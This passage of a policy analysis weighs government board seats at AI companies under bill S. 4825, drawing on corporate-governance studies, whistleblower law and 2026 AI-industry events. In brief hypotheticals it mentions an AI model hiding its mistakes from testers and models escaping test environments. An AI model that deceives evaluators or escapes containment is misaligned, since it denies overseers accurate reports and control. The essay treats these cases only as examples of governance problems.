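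Some companies are always more dangerous than others, so Fisman and Wang also compared each company's death rates across years. The rates were higher in years when the company had a connected executive. This rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation, but a company might hire a former mayor just as it expands into riskier work, which would also raise its death rate. Hidden deaths also make the data less reliable, although if connected companies found it easier to hide them, the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

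Connected companies also seem to have faced less scrutiny. Some companies had a connected executive for only part of the period. In years when none of their workers died, the press reported no major safety violations at these companies while they were connected, compared with a rate of 4.6% while they were not. This difference could be chance, because such reports were rare. In years when workers died, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection. Political ties may therefore have kept inspectors away before an accident but not protected the company afterward.

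The government held larger stakes in the connected companies, but controlling for those stakes did not change the link between connections and deaths. This suggests that an executive's contacts mattered separately from state ownership. State involvement could also make workers safer, because politicians may care more than businesspeople about workers' welfare. Fisman and Wang cite a 2014 study by Dong and colleagues as evidence for this view from China.

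### When regulators' careers depended on safety

Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which allowed safety regulators and other local officials to be promoted only if their area met its safety target, including a ceiling on deaths. One province introduced such a rule in 2005, and 20 of the 31 had done so by mid-2014.

Death rates fell after provinces adopted the rules, mainly at connected companies. Fisman and Wang call this evidence suggestive because provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and those that depended more on coal were more likely to do so. But the pattern is what we would expect if regulators had been avoiding well-connected companies until the rules gave them a personal reason to inspect them.

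Pollution fines at connected companies also fell after the rules took effect. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their influence to avoid pollution controls once it no longer protected them from safety inspections. But fines do not measure emissions, so the companies might also have polluted less.

Something similar could happen if an AI safety agency judged its officials by a single number. Officials whose careers depended on how many models escaped from test environments might pay less attention to biological weapons tests, and might encourage developers to classify escapes as minor faults. A worker's death is much harder to reclassify, although some Chinese coal companies reportedly pressed families to keep quiet about deaths.

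### Why the bank result looks better

Four features of the bank programme might explain its better results, but the studies support them unevenly.

| Feature | Relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | Banks bunched just below the threshold, and capital ratios fell after the Treasury announced the end of the policy | Good, for the effect of the threat on managers |
| An independent enforcer | Deaths at connected Chinese companies fell when regulators' promotion depended on safety | Partial, because the rule changed regulators' incentives and did not make them independent |
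| A narrow mandate | All the bank directors had the same duty to the bank and its shareholders, so there was no group with wider goals to compare them with | Conjecture |
| A temporary stay | The Treasury's right to appoint directors ended once a bank met its payment conditions, but most of the directors stayed on after their banks left the programme | Conjecture |

In the bank programme, too, enforcement was not fully independent of the investor. The Treasury made the investments, and it also houses one of the main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

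How the Treasury chose its directors may matter as much as any of these features. Only one of the 26 was known to have worked with the bank's chief executive before. Experienced, independent directors might have helped a weak bank no matter who appointed them. To separate the effect of good directors from that of government appointment, the study would have needed to compare these banks with others where private investors chose equally qualified people.

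The studies also measured different outcomes. Mücke and colleagues examined loans, profits and pay, while the other two studies examined violations and deaths. In the Chinese data, connected companies had a return on assets about 1.7 percentage points higher than similar companies, but more of their workers died. Measuring only profits would have made political ties look beneficial. The improvement at the banks is therefore weak evidence that a government director would make an AI company safer.

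### Applying the results to AI companies

S. 4825 lacks a clear trigger for government seats, the best-supported feature of the bank programme. The government would receive its seats however safely a company behaved, so managers could not avoid government directors by behaving safely. Making the seats conditional on the company's conduct would give managers that incentive, though the government would know less about the company until it appointed its directors.

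Hiring former officials is closer to the Chinese case. Under Fisman and Wang's definition, Chris Liddell, the former White House official on Anthropic's board, would count as connected only if he chaired the board or became a senior executive. The risk they identified comes from regulators who hesitate to inspect a politically connected company. An AI safety agency could reduce that risk by inspecting every large developer on a fixed schedule, so that no official had to decide whether to offend a connected one.

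## Whether staff and managers still speak up

When inspectors hesitate to visit a politically connected company, warnings have to come from the people inside it. A government director could discourage those warnings. Managers might tell the board less, other directors might stop objecting, and employees might stop reporting dangers to anyone. No published study appears to have measured any of these effects in an AI company. The evidence is indirect and comes from economic models, board records in Israel and China, and the behaviour of AI staff in 2026 at companies without a government seat.

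### When a strict board hears less

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why a chief executive might keep useful information from a board. In their model, the board advises and monitors the chief executive, who knows more about the company and likes being in control. Sharing information brings better advice, but it also helps the board overrule the chief executive.

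A board with aims similar to the chief executive's will use the information it receives mostly to advise, while a more independent board will monitor harder and intervene more often. If the board is too independent, the chief executive is better off withholding information. The board then gives worse advice and knows less when it intervenes, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier board.

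Suppose a new AI model sometimes hides its mistakes from testers, and the head of the lab isn't sure how serious this is. A friendly board might suggest consulting an outside expert. But if the board has a federal director who is likely to demand a six-month delay, the head of the lab has a reason to run more tests before telling the board.

Adams and Ferreira's analysis suggests having separate boards monitor and advise managers, so that strict monitoring doesn't discourage managers from sharing information with the advisory board. Volkswagen has a separate supervisory board, but its members apparently still heard nothing about the emissions fraud.

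Profit smoothing fell at American banks with Treasury-chosen directors, which is weak evidence against the model's prediction. But auditors check a bank's profits, and an AI company can much more easily leave its doubts about an AI system out of a report.

### How much detail a report can carry

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows how much an informed person will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something different. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) works through the standard numerical example, which can be adapted to the release of an AI model.

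A manager knows how ready the model is. This readiness, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The manager sends a report to a director, who then decides how widely to release the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (to everyone). The director wants the release to equal θ, but the manager wants it to equal θ + *b*. The bias *b* is the gap between what the two would do given the same evidence. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual release and the one they wanted.

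When a manager wants a wider release than the director does, the director can't rely on exact reports from the manager. If the director believed them, the manager would exaggerate, and the director would learn to discount the reports. Broad grades can still be credible, because a manager who exaggerates has to do so by a whole grade, which may lead to a wider release than even the manager wants.

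For the grades to hold, a manager exactly on the boundary between two of them must be indifferent between reporting one or the other. This makes each grade 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest grade has width *w*, then *N* grades fill the scale when

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *w* must be greater than zero, *N* grades are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, this allows three grades (0.6) but not four (1.2).

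| Bias *b* | Most grades possible | Boundaries between grades | Reduction in the director's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | None | 0% |

The last column compares the report with no report at all. At *b* = 0.3 there is only one grade, so the manager sends the same message whatever the tests found.

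Bad grades are also more precise than good ones. With *b* = 0.05, the worst grade covers only the bottom 13% of the scale, while the best covers more than half of it. With *b* = 0.2, the manager gives the same reassuring report for 90% of possible models.

The bias measures how far the director's aims differ from the managers', not how strict the director is. A director from a safety agency might be more cautious than the managers, as in the example. One from the Defense Department might want a faster release than they do. The managers would then exaggerate the danger, and the director would learn little from their warnings. A cautious director at a cautious company might hear more than an ordinary investor would, because the director's aims are closer to the managers'.

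The example assumes that lying carries no penalty and that nobody can verify the report, so it is misleading when a director has access to test records and could catch a false grade. It also assumes that only one person is informed and that this person knows the truth. At General Motors, the engineers investigating the ignition switch did not understand it themselves, so even an honest manager could not have explained the danger to the board.

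People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's laboratory games, reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005), senders' messages contained more information than even the theory's most informative outcome allows, and receivers relied on them more than predicted. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, senders who could use ordinary language still exaggerated and still revealed more than predicted, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on restricting what people can write. Earlier experiments did support the prediction that a wider gap in aims reduces the information that gets through. The figures in the table are therefore too pessimistic for real boards, although the direction is probably right.

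### State-appointed directors in Israel

Board minutes show what directors do with the information they get. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) examines a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies, covering 2,459 items across 402 board and committee meetings. The state owned nine of the companies completely and about half of each of the other two, and ministers appointed the directors.

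The boards rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of decisions, and in 1% of decisions on business matters. In the average company, 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, but in many cases the minority then voted with the majority.

The chief executive attended almost every meeting and could make disagreement uncomfortable. Two of the boards thought their company's annual budget should be much smaller. One sent it back for large cuts. The other approved it unchanged after the chief executive said that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence.

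Managers also controlled what reached the board. In 99% of decisions they offered it a single option. One chief executive chose a major business partner without a board vote and told the directors afterwards. At another company, the operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors pushed that chief executive out, but only after many months.

The boards were still active in 63% of the meetings, where they asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. State ownership may not explain the low rate of dissent, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not compare these boards with those of private companies, and earlier interviews with directors of private American companies described similar behaviour. But the minutes are evidence against the idea that a director appointed by a minister will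 naturally challenge managers.

### Who dissents on Chinese boards

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) found 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Only 5.9% of independent directors ever did so, and about 3% of companies had a dissenting vote in a given year.

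Jiang and colleagues estimated that the odds of dissent were about 27% lower where the state was the largest shareholder, after adjusting for profits, board size and other differences. That would reduce a 3% chance to roughly 2.2%. They suggest that a powerful shareholder influences who joins the board, so outspoken people are less likely to get a seat. If so, the gap may be due more to who is selected than to fear of speaking up. Research covering the years to 2016 found that independent directors also dissented less when the company's chairman held a political position.

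The evidence on former officials is mixed. When directors of the same company split over a proposal, the odds that a former official dissented were about half those for a director outside the main professions, such as law, accounting and banking. But this comparison covers only boards on which somebody had already dissented, and the difference disappeared in a wider sample that included companies without any dissent.

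Directors' personal dependence on the chair seems to affect whether they dissent. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. They also found that 27% of dissents came in the 60 days before either the chair or the director departed, a period that made up 4% of an average director's time on the board. The rate of dissent in that period was about nine times as high as at other times.

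That relief may be weaker where the state is involved. According to Ma and Khanna, the Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies from one board to another, so a director who offends a chair may meet the same person again. S. 4825, the Sanders bill, could create a similar problem by giving one commission seats at every large American AI company, since a director or employee who fell out with the government could not escape it by moving to a competitor.

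The two studies disagree on whether dissent harms a director's career. Ma and Khanna estimated that dissent cost directors more than 10% of their annual income, because many left the director job market. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained more seats at other companies and faced fewer penalties when regulators punished the company. The results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues counted individual votes, whereas Ma and Khanna used opinions that the independent directors had to publish jointly.

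Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but it alerted outsiders. Jiang and colleagues found that after directors dissented, press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level, share prices fell by 2.6% on average, banks lent less and regulators took more action. These effects depended on the dissent being disclosed. American companies do not have to publish their directors' votes, so a director who opposed the release of an AI model might lose the vote without any regulator hearing about it.

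### What AI employees did in 2026

Employees of AI companies spoke out often in 2026, including against the government. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their employers to keep the limits that Anthropic was defending. The organisers let people sign anonymously. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief as individuals in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon.

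The largest protest came on July 28, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the U.S. government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The best-known resignations of the autumn concerned the companies' conduct. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Others criticised the industry and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment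 science at Anthropic, for example, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

There is little direct evidence that fear of the state kept anyone quiet. In their court brief, the employees argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI's risks, but they were predicting this while speaking openly themselves. The anonymous signatures on the February letter could equally reflect fear of an employer or fear of the state. People who stayed silent left no record, so the number of letters doesn't indicate how many held back.

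Even without a board seat, the government can frighten individual employees. It can revoke the security clearance an engineer needs for military work or refuse to renew a visa. In June it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's own models. A federal director who knew which employees had objected inside the company could make such threats more credible. Board papers often name the staff who wrote them, so an engineer might be more careful about what to write down even if the director had no wish to punish anyone.

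No case from 2026 shows whether employees speak up less because they assume an official has already checked, since none of the companies involved had a government director.

### Where an employee can report

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger has to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of suspected lawbreaking.

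California's SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. If the federal government owned half the company, a report to a federal authority could reach the department that held the shares. The attorney general would then be the only recipient who worked for neither the company nor its largest shareholder. Reporting to the attorney general would be of little use for classified work, since an employee generally cannot give classified information to a state official.

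Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Only an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report is excluded from receiving it. A government director would receive employees' warnings automatically, which would fill one of the gaps in S. 4825. But if an employee reported that the Defense Department was pressing the company to skip a test, any director the department had chosen would also receive the report, unless the employee had accused that director personally.

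The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. People could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Being able to report to Congress matters most if the government is an owner, because opposition members have no reason to protect the administration's investment.

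Under the bill, an employee would first take a complaint to the Labor Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. The employee could take the case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Both measures deal with retaliation by an employer. Neither would do much for an engineer whose security clearance the government revoked.

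### When a company counts as the government

The First Amendment protects Americans against the government, so it normally gives employees no right to free speech against a private company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court decided when a company counts as part of the government for this purpose. Michael Lebron, an artist, had arranged to rent a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, rejected the work and argued that it was a private company.

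The court ruled against Amtrak by eight votes to one. It held that a company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by a special law to pursue governmental aims and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met these conditions. Congress had set it up to preserve passenger trains, and the president chose six of its nine directors.

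An AI company with a half-federal board would probably fail the test, because half is not a majority and Congress did not create OpenAI or Anthropic. The penalties and share buybacks in S. 4825 could push the government's stake above half, but the company would still have begun as an ordinary private business. The argument for treating a company as the government would be somewhat stronger if the bill had forced a larger company, such as Google, to spin it off, since it would then exist only because of a federal law.

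Courts have applied the word "permanent" strictly. Caroline Herron, a former consultant at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, said the company had ended her work because she criticised its handling of a federal programme for struggling homeowners. A federal agency had controlled Fannie Mae since 2008, and the Treasury had the right to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares. But in 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Herron's free-speech claim, holding that Fannie Mae was not part of the government because the agency's control was supposed to be temporary. An AI employee could easily end up in the same position, with no constitutional claim against an employer that the government has the power to influence.

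Even if a safety tester convinced a court that their company counted as the government, the First Amendment might not help them much. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The tester might have protection for a newspaper article about AI risk but none for an internal report describing a dangerous result.

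An employee could still have a claim against an official who demanded the dismissal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The employee would have to prove coercion, which is harder when the official sits on the board and can say she was only giving her opinion as a director.

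### A government director as a route for warnings

A government director could also make it easier for staff and managers to speak up. The chief executive cannot fire her, she can raise a warning at a board meeting, and she does not depend on the company for her career. During the test behind the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the advice to let the test continue could have gone to such a director.

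Nuclear regulation offers a model for helping staff speak up. Workers at American plants can take a concern privately to the resident inspector, a named person on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a duty to follow up. Federal law protects workers who do this, and the Commission can fine a company that retaliates.

Employees who report to a federal director would not automatically have the same protection. SB 53 covers reports to a federal authority or to a manager with authority over the employee, and it is unclear whether a single director counts as either. A serving official on the board might count as a federal authority, but a retired banker chosen by a commission probably would not. The director's duties to the company could also oblige her to tell the other directors what an employee told her, so she could not safely promise to keep the employee's name secret.

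A law that created government seats could name the director as a protected recipient of employee complaints and state whom she may tell. It should also keep a way for employees to report federal pressure to someone outside the federal government, such as the state attorney general. The agency that appoints the director should have no say over the clearances or visas of employees who bring complaints to her.

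Researchers could check whether such seats reduced the number of warnings. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymous totals of employees' reports every year from 2027. Those totals will not identify companies, but each large developer will have its own quarterly record. If the government took seats at only some companies, researchers could compare reports there with reports elsewhere, and use anonymous staff surveys to tell whether a fall meant fewer problems or more fear. S. 4825 would make that comparison much harder, because it would give the government seats at all the large developers at about the same time.
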